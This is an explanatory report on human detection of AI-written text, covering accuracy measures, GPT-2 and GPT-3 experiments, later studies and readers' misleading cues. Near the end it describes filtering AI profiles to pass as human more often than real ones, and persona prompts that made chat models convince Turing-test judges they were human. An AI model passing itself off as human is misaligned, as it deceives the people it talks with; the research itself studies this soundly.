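# How well people can tell AI-written text from human writing as language models grow

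## What the accuracy figure measures

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Both are base models, trained only to continue text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the further training that chat models such as ChatGPT go through. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues, and its developers then tune it towards the answers that people or other AI systems prefer.

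Since GPT-2 appeared, researchers have tested whether people can tell text written by language models from human writing, and they usually report accuracy as a single percentage. For GPT-3 it was about 52%, barely better than guessing. That figure became a standard reference point, but it is easy to read too much into it.

### The test

In the standard test, a reader sees a series of texts, half from a language model and half from people, and judges whether a person or a model wrote each one. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues used 150 excerpts of human web text and 150 from GPT-2. Readers could choose from four answers: definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. Researchers commonly merge such grades into "human" and "machine" and count how many are right.

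Detection accuracy is the share of texts that a reader correctly identifies as human-written or AI-written. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when half the texts are AI-written. But if 80 of 100 texts were AI-written, a reader could score 80% by answering "AI" every time.

Two error rates lie behind the accuracy figure. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the reader labels as AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader wrongly labels as AI-written. With equal halves,

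accuracy = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), participants recognised 53% of the AI texts and 61% of the human ones. The true positive rate was therefore 53% and the false positive rate 39%. The accuracy, which is the average of the two recognition rates, was 57%.

The chance that an "AI" verdict is correct depends on the share of texts that are AI-written, so it can differ from the accuracy measured in a balanced test. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers an automatic detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 essays of which 100 are AI-written, it would flag 95 of those and 495 human ones, so about 16% of the flagged essays would be AI-written.

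### Skill and habit

Suppose two people each read 50 AI-written and 50 human-written texts. One is trusting and the other suspicious.

| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged as AI | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Human texts flagged as AI | 18 of 50 (36%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Correct answers | 20 + 32 = 52 | 45 + 7 = 52 |
| Accuracy | 52% | 52% |
| d′ | about 0.1 | about 0.2 |

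A trusting reader and a suspicious reader can both score 52%, even though the first misses most of the AI texts and the second labels nearly every text as AI-written. The difference would matter to a teacher, because the suspicious reader would accuse students who wrote their own work.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two things that the accuracy figure mixes together. It assumes that each text leaves the reader with an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions scatter along a bell curve, with the curve for AI texts shifted somewhat to one side of the curve for human texts. The reader answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some cut-off. The cut-off, or criterion, is the reader's habit. The distance between the two curves is the reader's skill, and its measure is the sensitivity index:

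d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the trusting reader d′ is −0.25 + 0.36, or about 0.1. For the suspicious reader it is 1.28 − 1.08, or about 0.2. The suspicious reader has twice the sensitivity and wastes half of it on an extreme cut-off: with a neutral one, the same skill would give an accuracy of 54%. (One test of 100 texts could not establish this. Someone who guesses throughout will often land five texts above or below 50, which is why researchers pool many readers.)

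The formula gives no finite value when a reader flags every AI text, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of flagged items and 1 to the total, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

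Real readers tend to favour one answer. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested readers on a mix of human and GPT-3 stories, news articles and recipes. They answered "human" about two thirds of the time, although only half the texts were. They recognised between 34% and 37% of GPT-3's texts, depending on the genre, and their overall accuracy was 49.9%. Chein and colleagues' participants also favoured "human", but their average d′ of 0.40 shows some ability to tell the texts apart.

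The format of the question also affects the score. In a second task, Chein and colleagues showed a human and an AI social media comment side by side, and accuracy rose to 78%. Signal detection theory predicts some gain from being able to compare, but only to about 61% for a d′ of 0.40. The comments were probably also easier to judge, and the researchers suggest both explanations. Percentages from side-by-side tests are therefore not directly comparable with those from single texts.

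### The best possible judge

The best possible judge would know how likely people and the model each were to produce any given text, and would name the more likely source. This judge would still make mistakes on texts that either source could have written.

The total variation distance measures how far apart the two columns of the list are. Take the gap between the two probabilities for each text, add up all the gaps, and halve the sum. The result is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if there is no text that both could produce. As Schnell sets out, it fixes the ceiling for any judge, human or machine:

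best possible accuracy = 1/2 + (total variation distance) / 2.

Suppose there are only three possible texts, which people write with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model writes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The probabilities differ by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and half the sum of these differences is 0.3. The best possible accuracy is 50% plus half of 0.3, or 65%.

Total variation distance also limits how far any judge's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit. In the example above, both readers have a gap of four percentage points (40 against 36, 90 against 86). If that gap is not due to chance, the distance is at least 0.04, but it could be as high as 1. Human accuracy sets only a lower limit on how different the two kinds of text are, so 52% accuracy does not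 show that they are alike.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives an extreme example. Suppose people write any of a thousand sentences with equal probability, while a model always writes the same one of those sentences. A reader who sees one sentence at a time and does not know what the model tends to write can only guess whether a person or the model wrote it, but one who does know would be right 99.95% of the time.

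In experiments, automatic detectors have identified AI-written text more accurately than readers have. Ippolito and colleagues varied how GPT-2 chose its words. When it could pick only from the 40 most likely next words, student readers scored 64% and an automatic detector 88%. With a wider choice, the students scored 77% and the detector 81%. Unlikely words produce odd phrases and contradictions, which people notice. A narrow choice avoids those but overuses common words, which a program can count far better than a reader can. OpenAI's own detector for GPT-2 text was right about 95% of the time. With newer chat models, the gap between readers and detectors can be wider. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separated 350 AI-written from 100 human-written public comments in Japanese with 99.8% accuracy, using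 little more than counts of function words, word classes and phrase patterns. Fewer than half of their 403 readers recognised the one human comment in the survey as human.

Readers can see some of the signs of AI writing that they miss when asked who wrote a text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of online profiles, and 51.7% of their answers were correct. They asked other people only whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive. A rule that called a profile AI-written when at least one in three of these raters said it was either was right 58.8% of the time.

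### Longer texts

More text should make detection easier. An ideal judge cannot do worse with more text, since it could always ignore the addition. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if someone collects many independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as the two sources are not identical. If the distance for a single sample is halved, the judge needs about four times as many samples.

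For example, a judge might be right about each sentence 52% of the time and go with the majority of these verdicts. If the sentences were independent evidence, the judge would be right about 66% of the time after 100 sentences and about 90% after 1,000. But sentences in one essay are not independent, and Schnell cautions that without further assumptions, the error is not guaranteed to shrink to zero.

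People don't necessarily use the extra evidence in a longer excerpt. Ippolito and colleagues showed readers 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and then kept doubling the excerpt, up to 192. University students who had gone through ten examples together improved as they read on and ended at 71.4% accuracy. Crowd workers without that preparation stayed around 50% even on the longest excerpts. The slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than an ideal judge, is an input to one forecast of AI progress.

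### Averages, and scores below 50%

An average accuracy of 50% may mean that readers split evenly on every text. It may also mean that nearly all of them get the same half of the texts right and the other half wrong, in which case they aren't guessing. Actual results lie in between. Readers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues were right 50% to 52% of the time, but they agreed with one another more than guessers would because they relied on the same mistaken cues, such as taking first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author. In the Japanese survey, 56.8% of readers spotted one AI-written comment and only 25.6% spotted another. The survey used one comment per model, so this spread is weak evidence about which model writes most convincingly. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports a similar spread across thirteen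 models. Every model had some items that most readers took for human and at least 12% that most readers did not.

The accuracy figure also averages across readers. In a study by Chein and colleagues, the best tenth of readers were right more than 70% of the time, against 57% for the whole group. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent experiments on text, images and voices and found that most published only pooled figures, which don't show how individuals did.

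In a balanced test, a reader who always answers "human" gets exactly 50%, as does one who always answers "AI", so a habit of favoring one answer cannot push accuracy below 50%. Laubrock, writing about language models as judges of authorship, concludes that sensitivity below chance means the judge has the evidence in reverse order. A reader who reliably scores 40% could score 60% by swapping every answer, so the two scores are equally good evidence that the texts differ. Jakesch and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by selecting AI-written profiles that matched people's mistaken cues. Readers called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, against 51.7% for profiles by real people. In a balanced test, those rates would give an accuracy of 43%.

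A low accuracy figure may cover only the machine-written texts. The lowest figure in the review by Ramos is 28%, from 20 university instructors judging translations. As the review words it, this is the chance of correctly identifying a machine translation, which is a true positive rate. A habit of answering "human" is enough to bring that rate below 50%.

### Detection, credibility and preference

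Everything so far concerns whether people can tell who wrote a text. Researchers have also asked whether a text is believable and which of two texts people prefer. Reports of "human-like" AI writing often don't distinguish between these three questions.

A credibility score measures how believable a text seems. In a survey for OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Sarah Kreps and a colleague gave each respondent one news story from GPT-2 and asked how credible it was. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), which introduced a news-writing model called Grover, had workers rate whether an article's style was consistent, whether its content made sense and whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source. None of these questions was about whether a machine wrote the text. A reader can suspect that a program wrote a story and still find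 it plausible, or find a human-written story implausible. Credibility scores also have no chance level, so they can't be compared with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

People can think well of AI-written text whether or not they can identify it. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers of poetry identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. These results may be connected, because readers who assume that better poems are written by humans will guess wrong when they prefer the AI poems. In *A moral Turing test*, participants recognised AI-written moral judgements more often than chance and still found them persuasive. Clark and colleagues recommend that developers judge a model's text by how useful it is to the people who need it, not by how human it seems.

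## Experiments that compared models of different sizes

The idea that AI-written text becomes harder to detect as models grow comes largely from studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3 done between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI built both models in several sizes, so researchers could compare small and large versions of the same system.

### How credible readers found GPT-2's news stories

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the 124-million-parameter version that month, followed by versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the delays gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the risks as the models grew. Sarah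 Kreps of Cornell University, one of those partners, worked with Miles McCain to test how convincing the three larger versions were.

Kreps and McCain gave each model the opening of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. In their surveys from July to September 2019, they picked the three or four most readable stories out of every 20 by hand, as a propagandist with some time to spare might do. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published version of the study, they rejected stories for bad grammar, factual errors such as a wrong job title, or a change of subject, in one case from Kim Jong Un to Easter cake.

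About 66% of readers found the hand-picked stories from the 355M model credible. For the 774M and 1.5B models, the figure was about 75%, close to the result for the real article, and one story from the 774M model scored higher than the real article. The prompts differed between sizes, since the 355M model always received two opening sentences and the larger models sometimes received only one. But a longer opening should have helped the 355M model, so it can't explain why that model did worst.

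Hand-picked stories show a model at its best. In October 2019 Kreps and McCain ran another survey with almost no editing. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished last sentences. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers converted the sum of the three ratings to a credibility score out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model.

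Each step roughly doubled the size of the model, but the second step produced less than a third of the first step's gain. With 200 readers per model, the researchers could not distinguish the second gain from chance. However, 19 readers gave the largest model perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

Many readers noticed that a story was inaccurate or named no sources, but still rated it credible because the events seemed plausible. One reader of a 355M story, however, objected to its two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Readers' tolerance of errors helps explain why the scores were so close. Larger models improved more in accuracy than in clarity or believability, and readers cared more about believability.

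Some readers suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the story had no human author. The surveys did not ask whether a person had written it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, nevertheless conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". The credibility ratings support the narrower claim that readers with no particular reason to suspect that a machine wrote the stories can find them about as believable as a newspaper's, at least when someone has removed the bad ones.

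The surveys also influenced OpenAI's decisions. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the Times, and wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. By November, OpenAI was "more inclined to release" the 1.5B model because its text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the 774M model, which people could already use (6.91 compared with 6.72). OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

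### Automatic detectors on the same models

OpenAI also tested how well programs could detect text from each size of GPT-2. Its simplest detector used only the words and pairs of words that appeared in a text, giving less weight to those common across all texts. On an even mix of human and AI text, it was right 88% of the time for the 124M model but only 74% for the 1.5B model. The decline was much smaller, from 97% to 93%, when the models were limited to the 40 most likely next words.

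The detector that reached about 95% on the 1.5B model was more sophisticated. OpenAI built it from RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words and is better suited to analysing text than to writing it. The larger GPT-2 models were much harder to detect by counting words, but a better detector could still find plenty of evidence in their text.

Detectors trained on text from the larger GPT-2 models also worked well on text from the smaller ones, but those trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that detection would become harder as models grew. It also considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work on its own. In August it had estimated that a system in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

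### The GPT-3 news experiment

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, asked readers directly whether a person or a machine had written each text. They tested eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight had processed the same amount of text in training, which makes this an unusually clean comparison of sizes. (A larger model needs more computation to process the same text, so the computation spent on training also grew about 1,400-fold.)

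The researchers took 25 news articles, averaging 215 words, from the website newser.com. They gave each model an article's headline and subtitle, along with three other news articles to show the format, and had it generate five versions. A program then chose the version closest in length to the original, so nobody could pick the most convincing one.

About 80 people in the United States judged each model, and nobody took part twice. Half of each group took quiz A and half took quiz B. For each headline, one quiz had the human article and the other had the model's version, so the human and AI texts covered the same topics. Readers chose from five answers, ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

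The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers, which made up between 4% and 9% of the total, when they calculated accuracy. Counting each one as half right instead would lower the averages by less than two points.

Another group judged articles from a deliberately bad model, a small one that saw no headline or examples and chose its words more randomly. These readers were right 86% of the time, which shows that participants were paying attention and could tell AI-written articles from human ones when the AI text was bad enough.

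| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Value on refitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model (160 million) | 86% | 83–90% | – |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 71% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 67% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 65% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 64% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 61% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 59% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 57% |
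| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 51% |

The experiment gives good evidence that readers did better than guessing with the 13-billion-parameter model, but not with the largest model, where the confidence interval for their accuracy includes 50%. Readers spent more time on the articles as the models grew, so the decline in accuracy doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort.

The decline was uneven, though. Accuracy was 61% at 350 million parameters, 68% at 760 million and 60% at 6.7 billion. Most of the fall happened between the two smallest models and above 6.7 billion parameters. The rise at 760 million may be partly due to who took part, since the researchers excluded 24 of that group's 81 participants for failing an internet check, more than in any other group. It may also depend on which articles the model wrote. The confidence intervals account for differences between readers but not between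 articles.

Accuracy varied widely between articles. Only 12% of answers were correct for one article by the 175-billion-parameter model, about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. It included membership figures, a history of earlier splits and references to The Washington Post. Accuracy was only 61% even for the easiest article to spot, which was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo and quoted a television host saying "You can change your mind" again and again.

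Brown and colleagues mention that many participants scored below 50%, as some always will when readers guess.

People were no better at identifying the largest model's text when the articles were longer. The researchers repeated the test with 12 world news articles from Reuters and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words. They showed each article in three stages and added comprehension questions to encourage closer reading. Accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter model was again 52%, with an interval of 48% to 57%, compared with 88% for the deliberately bad model. This agrees with the result for crowd workers in the study by Ippolito and colleagues.

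### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues drew a curve through their eight results, using a power law:

accuracy = a × N^(−b).

N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. In a power law, multiplying N by ten always multiplies the accuracy by the same factor.

The last column of the table comes from an unweighted refit of the eight averages, which was done for this report and is not in the paper. It gives b ≈ 0.046, so every tenfold increase in parameters cuts accuracy by about a tenth of its value, for example from 60% to 54%. The curve reaches 50% at about 250 billion parameters, not far above GPT-3's size. It is off by five or six percentage points for the two smallest models and by at most about three for the others.

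A power law has no floor at the chance level of 50%, so beyond the largest model the curve continues down to about 47% accuracy at one trillion parameters and 42% at ten trillion. Accuracy would fall that low only if the texts systematically misled readers. Brown and colleagues point out that this could happen if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people do, but the downward trend in their data is not evidence that it will.

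An equally simple curve describes the margin by which accuracy exceeds 50%, which fell from 26 points for the smallest model to 2 for the largest. This curve, a power law (again calculated for this report), roughly halves the margin with each tenfold increase in model size. It fits the eight results about as well as the other curve, but it gives 51% accuracy at one trillion parameters and never falls below chance. The experiment can't show which curve is right, because they differ by more than a few points only at the smallest size and beyond the largest. Neither is a sound basis for predicting how well people would do with larger models.

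### GPT-2 against GPT-3, and an attempt to train readers

People also did no better than chance on GPT-3's stories and recipes. In the study by Clark and colleagues, 780 people judged five texts each, and each person saw only one kind of text and the output of only one model. Accuracy was 57.9% for the largest GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, it fell from 62% to 48% for stories, from 57% to 51% for news and from 55% to 50% for recipes.

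Clark and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 isolates the effect of size less well than the comparison of the eight versions of GPT-3, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also trained on different collections of text. The researchers gave both models three sample texts to imitate, which suits GPT-3 but is not how people normally used GPT-2. They also cut every text at the first sentence ending after 100 words, which gave readers little text to judge.

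The study's main contribution was to ask readers for their reasons. Nearly half concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter concerned content. Readers also contradicted each other, with some taking a spelling mistake as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. One wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar, which was no longer true of GPT-3. Readers who took errors as a sign of a machine were looking for the faults of weaker systems, as a detector trained on smaller models would.

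Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new readers:

- Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar or style, gave an accuracy of 52%.
- Three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, gave 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with a human and an AI text from the same prompt, gave 53%.

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when the researchers combined the results for all three kinds of writing. The practice texts also changed what readers paid attention to, with half of the reasons they gave now concerning content, up from a quarter.

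Comparing true and false positive rates shows whether these readers became more skilled or just more suspicious. Clark and colleagues report the share of AI texts that readers caught (the true positive rate) and how often readers answered "human". If half the texts were AI-written, these figures also give the share of human texts mistaken for AI (the false positive rate). For stories, the true positive rate rose from 36% to 53% while the false positive rate stayed at about 40%, so readers had become better at telling the two apart. For news, the true positive rate rose from 37% to 45%, but the false positive rate rose almost as much, from about 32% to 39%, so most of the change came from readers being more suspicious.

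### Later comparisons

Few later experiments have asked people to judge text from several sizes of the same model. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a review, still cites the GPT-3 experiment as evidence that detection gets harder as models grow. *ArguGPT* (2023), a study of AI-written essays, cites it for the fall in people's accuracy to chance level. Newer models usually differ from older ones in training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

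Size alone may not make text more convincing. Larger models reliably predict the next word better, but better prediction does not always help a model pass as human. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players of an online game read passages that began with human writing and guessed where a machine had taken over. The researchers gave one model extra training on the kind of text used in the game. This nearly halved its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but contrary to their expectations it did not make the model better at fooling players. However, players were significantly better at spotting the change when a model chose from all possible next words than when it kept to the likelier ones.

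*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used automatic detectors to compare newer models of different sizes. The detectors identified AI-written social media replies with 70% to 80% accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters, was no more human-like than smaller models and sometimes less so. Emotional tone was the most consistent sign that a model had written a reply. Automatic detectors often pick up differences that readers miss, so this result doesn't show how people would have judged the same replies. But in a 2026 experiment with human readers, models with 7 billion parameters did as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

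## Ordinary readers and newer models

Since GPT-3, researchers have repeated the basic test with newer models and many kinds of text. Most of their participants are ordinary readers, meaning people who weren't selected for their experience with AI writing. The usual summary is that these readers still perform "near chance", but the results described this way are quite different from one another.

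### Thirty recent studies

For a systematic review published in April 2026, Ramos searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged whether a human or an AI had produced something. The search returned 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. Ramos screened the first 1,200 and stopped because none of the last 100 were suitable. Of the 44 studies that looked promising, 30 had a detection task, usable accuracy figures and adequate methods. Scopus may miss preprints and some computer science conferences, where much of this research appears.

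Some of the 30 studies used images or voices. The text studies gave 24 accuracy estimates, of which only two were clearly above 50%. In one study, 576 Hungarian readers were right 66% of the time about whether a person or an AI had written a narrative text. The other estimate came from a small experiment in which women chatted with an AI or a human experimenter. Those who knew their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

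The count of two out of 24 results above chance understates people's ability, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy course were right 97% and 99% of the time, but with a sample size of two, the confidence interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as above chance. Similarly, 63 German lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones, which gives an interval of roughly 48% to 72%. Such wide intervals are reasonable when generalising from a few readers to everyone else, but they aren't evidence that these readers were guessing.

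The 24 estimates range from 28% to 100%. The lowest is the true positive rate for machine translations, and the highest comes from two expert poets who both recognised one AI-written poem. Most of the others are between 50% and 60%. Trainee teachers correctly classified 49.9% of school essays, consumers 53% of restaurant reviews, and medical school admissions staff 56% of personal statements. The average for application statements and academic writing together, weighted by the number of readers, was 58%.

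A larger experiment produced a similar figure. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half of them AI-written. About 59% of the 7,943 usable answers were correct, more than guessing would explain. Readers found structured, factual formats easier than complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. They barely improved with practice. Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same mix of texts.

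### News from large and small models

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, compared six models on JudgeGPT, a website where visitors rate short news texts on two sliders. One runs from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments. Human and AI texts received almost the same average rating for authorship, and the average ratings were also similar across the six models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had no reliable advantage over models with 7 billion parameters.

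In the GPT-3 experiment, by contrast, accuracy fell from 60% to 52% between the versions with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because once readers are guessing about a small model's text, they can't do any worse with a larger model's unless its text actively misleads them. The newer small models are also chat models with further training, so they may write better news than a base model of the same size. GPT-4o could still be the better writer, but this test can't show it because readers' accuracy is close to chance for every model.

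The comparison between human and AI text is weaker than the total of 2,318 judgments implies, because about 98% of the texts were AI-written. If readers saw the texts in proportion, only around 46 judgments concerned human writing, and the margin of error on the difference between human and AI text is about 0.3 standard deviations. A true difference of that size would give an accuracy of about 56% in a balanced test. The study can therefore rule out that readers were good at the task, but not that they had the slight ability Chein and colleagues found.

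The comparison between models is more informative, because each model received between 147 and 532 judgments in *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026). On a scale from 0 for human to 1 for machine, GPT-4o's texts averaged 0.50, Mistral-7B's 0.52 and Gemma-7B's 0.55. Given the margins of error, GPT-4o's texts could be more human-like than Mistral's by at most about 0.07 and than Gemma's by at most about 0.09. The older GPT-3.5 had the most human-like average, 0.46, and its confidence interval did not overlap with Gemma's. The models therefore differed, but their scores did not follow the order of their size or age.

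The August paper is not an independent replication. Both papers refer to the same archived dataset, and the August model comparison uses 2,355 judgments, the same number implied by the statistics for the earlier comparison. The *JudgeGPT* documentation by aloth and the August paper both list 504 participants and 2,438 judgments in the archive. The figure of 1,054 participants is hard to explain because Loth and colleagues write that each person judged at least five texts, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

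Some of the project's other findings have not held up across its papers:

- In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which used 918 judgments, GPT-4's text seemed far more human than any other model's, with an average of 0.20 against 0.44 for the next best. The August comparison leaves GPT-4 out, and its counts leave at most 83 judgments for GPT-4 and human text combined.
- The two earlier papers report that people familiar with fake news were more accurate, with an identical correlation of 0.35 even though the second had more than twice as many judgments. In August the researchers found that these people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

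The August paper's main new result is that readers recognised 58.6% of the AI-written fake news as AI-written, but only 44.6% of the AI-written true news. They seem to have treated an implausible story as a sign of AI, which mixes up the two questions that the sliders were meant to separate. The 44.6% is a true positive rate, so it may reflect only a mild tendency to answer "human", although Loth and colleagues describe it as below chance. The exact values may also be unreliable, because the overall rate for AI text, 58.4%, would be possible only if almost none of the AI-written news were true.

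### The wrong cues

If AI text contains signs that people can notice, why do they do so badly? The most detailed answer comes from Jakesch and colleagues, whose experiments predate the current models. They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, using profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelance workers and people on a dating site. Offering a bonus for good scores did not raise accuracy above 52%, and neither did telling people after each answer whether they were right. (A later experiment, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), did find that feedback helped.)

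The Airbnb profiles came from a small model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and readers told them from real ones with an accuracy of about 52.2%. Readers of the GPT-3 news articles had scored 68% with a model of almost the same size. The profiles were much shorter, at 30 to 60 words, and GPT-2 had received extra training on nearly 29,000 real ones. Either difference could explain the lower accuracy.

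The researchers then compared the features that made readers suspect an AI with the features that AI-written profiles really had. The table shows how each feature changed the odds.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | up 10% | up 23% |
| Repetitive content | up 8% | up 47% |
| Grammatical problems | up 5% | down 15% |
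| Rare word pairs | up 4% | down 33% |
| Long words | up 3% | down 22% |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing, though they gave repetition too little weight. They also took the other three cues as signs of AI, but these were more common in human writing. They thought profiles that mentioned family or used the first person were more likely to be written by a person, although people and models wrote such profiles about equally often. Overall, the effects of the accurate and misleading cues roughly cancelled out.

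Readers are predictable because they make the same mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs on the participants' answers, and these could predict a new answer about 58% of the time. That is weak for any single answer, but it was enough to filter text. The researchers generated a large number of profiles, kept the 20% that the programs rated most likely to pass as human, and showed a sample to new readers. These profiles passed as human more often than real people's did, 65.7% of the time overall and 71% for freelance workers. This did not require a better model, so anyone with a record of readers' guesses could do the same.

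In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock, one of the researchers, compared the problem with lie detection, which people are bad at because they trust others by default. The same habit could help explain why readers in many of these studies favour the answer "human".

In poetry, wrong cues can push readers' accuracy below 50% even when the AI texts are not hand-picked. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. Each of 1,634 participants then read five real and five imitation poems for one poet, and 46.6% of their answers were correct. The five poems that participants least often judged to be human were all by human poets.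 Because half the poems were real, guessing would average 50%, so the lower score suggests that participants could tell the two kinds apart slightly but tended to label them the wrong way round.

Rhyme may have been one of the misleading cues. Readers tended to think that poems that rhymed throughout were human, although 89% of the AI poems did and only 40% of the human ones. Porter and Machery also suggest that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human ones for machine-made nonsense. In a second experiment, people gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them, but they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. About 90% of the readers in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, so their preferences are weak evidence of the poems' quality. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems in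 a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024).

### The same model with different instructions

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. Unlike someone reading a finished text, the judge can ask questions. Jones and Bergen ran this test with modern chat models, first reporting it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and then publishing an extended version as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

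The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who also took turns as the human for other judges. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen, then picked which one was human. Judges would pick a machine that is indistinguishable from people 50% of the time. A higher rate means that they found the machine more convincing than the real person.

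Jones and Bergen tested some of the models with two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The longer one added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the rates were 56% and 38%.

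Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that won 23% of its games. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI. Changing the instructions changed GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points, while readers' accuracy differed by 24 points between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-3. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but instructions can clearly matter as much as a large change in model size. The results of studies that try only one prompt may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model. This persona was also a strong prompt, because the researchers had picked it after trying five prompts on seven models.

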